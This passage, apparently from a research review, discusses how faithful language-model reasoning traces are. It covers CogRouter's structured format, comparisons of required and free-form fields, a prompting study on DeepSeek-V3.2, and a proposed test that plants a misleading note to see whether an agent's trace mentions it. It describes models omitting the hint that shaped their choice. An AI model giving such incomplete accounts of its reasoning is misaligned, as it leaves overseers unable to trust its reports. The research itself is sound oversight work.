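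Ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning don't change this measure, so CogRouter's training on backward explanations wouldn't change it either, even if the resulting traces were less faithful. Because of limitations like this, Sheffield and colleagues recommend using the measure alongside direct tests. A model can also write out a calculation it needs but omit the hint that made it choose that calculation.

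### Comparing prescribed and free formats

A direct comparison would have the same model solve the same problems with and without required fields, and measure faithfulness in both cases. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) includes a comparison of this kind for one Qwen3 model on maths problems. The model either writes numbered steps, each with a subgoal, its reasoning and a result, or organises its reasoning freely, and the researchers analyse both versions in the same way. Maths problems don't involve an environment, though, so this comparison can't show how a required field affects an agent's account of its actions.

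*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) changes the instructions instead of the fields. DeepSeek-V3.2 had to judge whether 100 short texts were positive or negative. When instructed to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, the model wrote more steps (17.6 on average, up from 12.3), but the score for how much its answers depended on those steps rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. Asking for the sentiment clues one by one raised the score from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

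The study tested two prompts on one model and one simple task, which is too little to support its conclusion that prompting can't create faithfulness. Its score also measures causal dependence, which isn't the same as faithfulness. The first result is still a useful warning for anyone who designs required fields, because it shows that a model can explain why a step matters without the step having any more effect than before.

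To test CogRouter's format, a researcher could add a misleading note to an environment, such as one saying that thermometers are kept in the bedroom. She would find steps where the agent almost never goes to the bedroom without the note but almost always does with it, then count how often the trace mentions the note. Repeating this at each thinking level, and with a free-form trace of similar length, would show whether the extra fields make the trace more likely to mention what influenced the action. The lengths need to be similar because a longer trace has more room to mention the note by chance.
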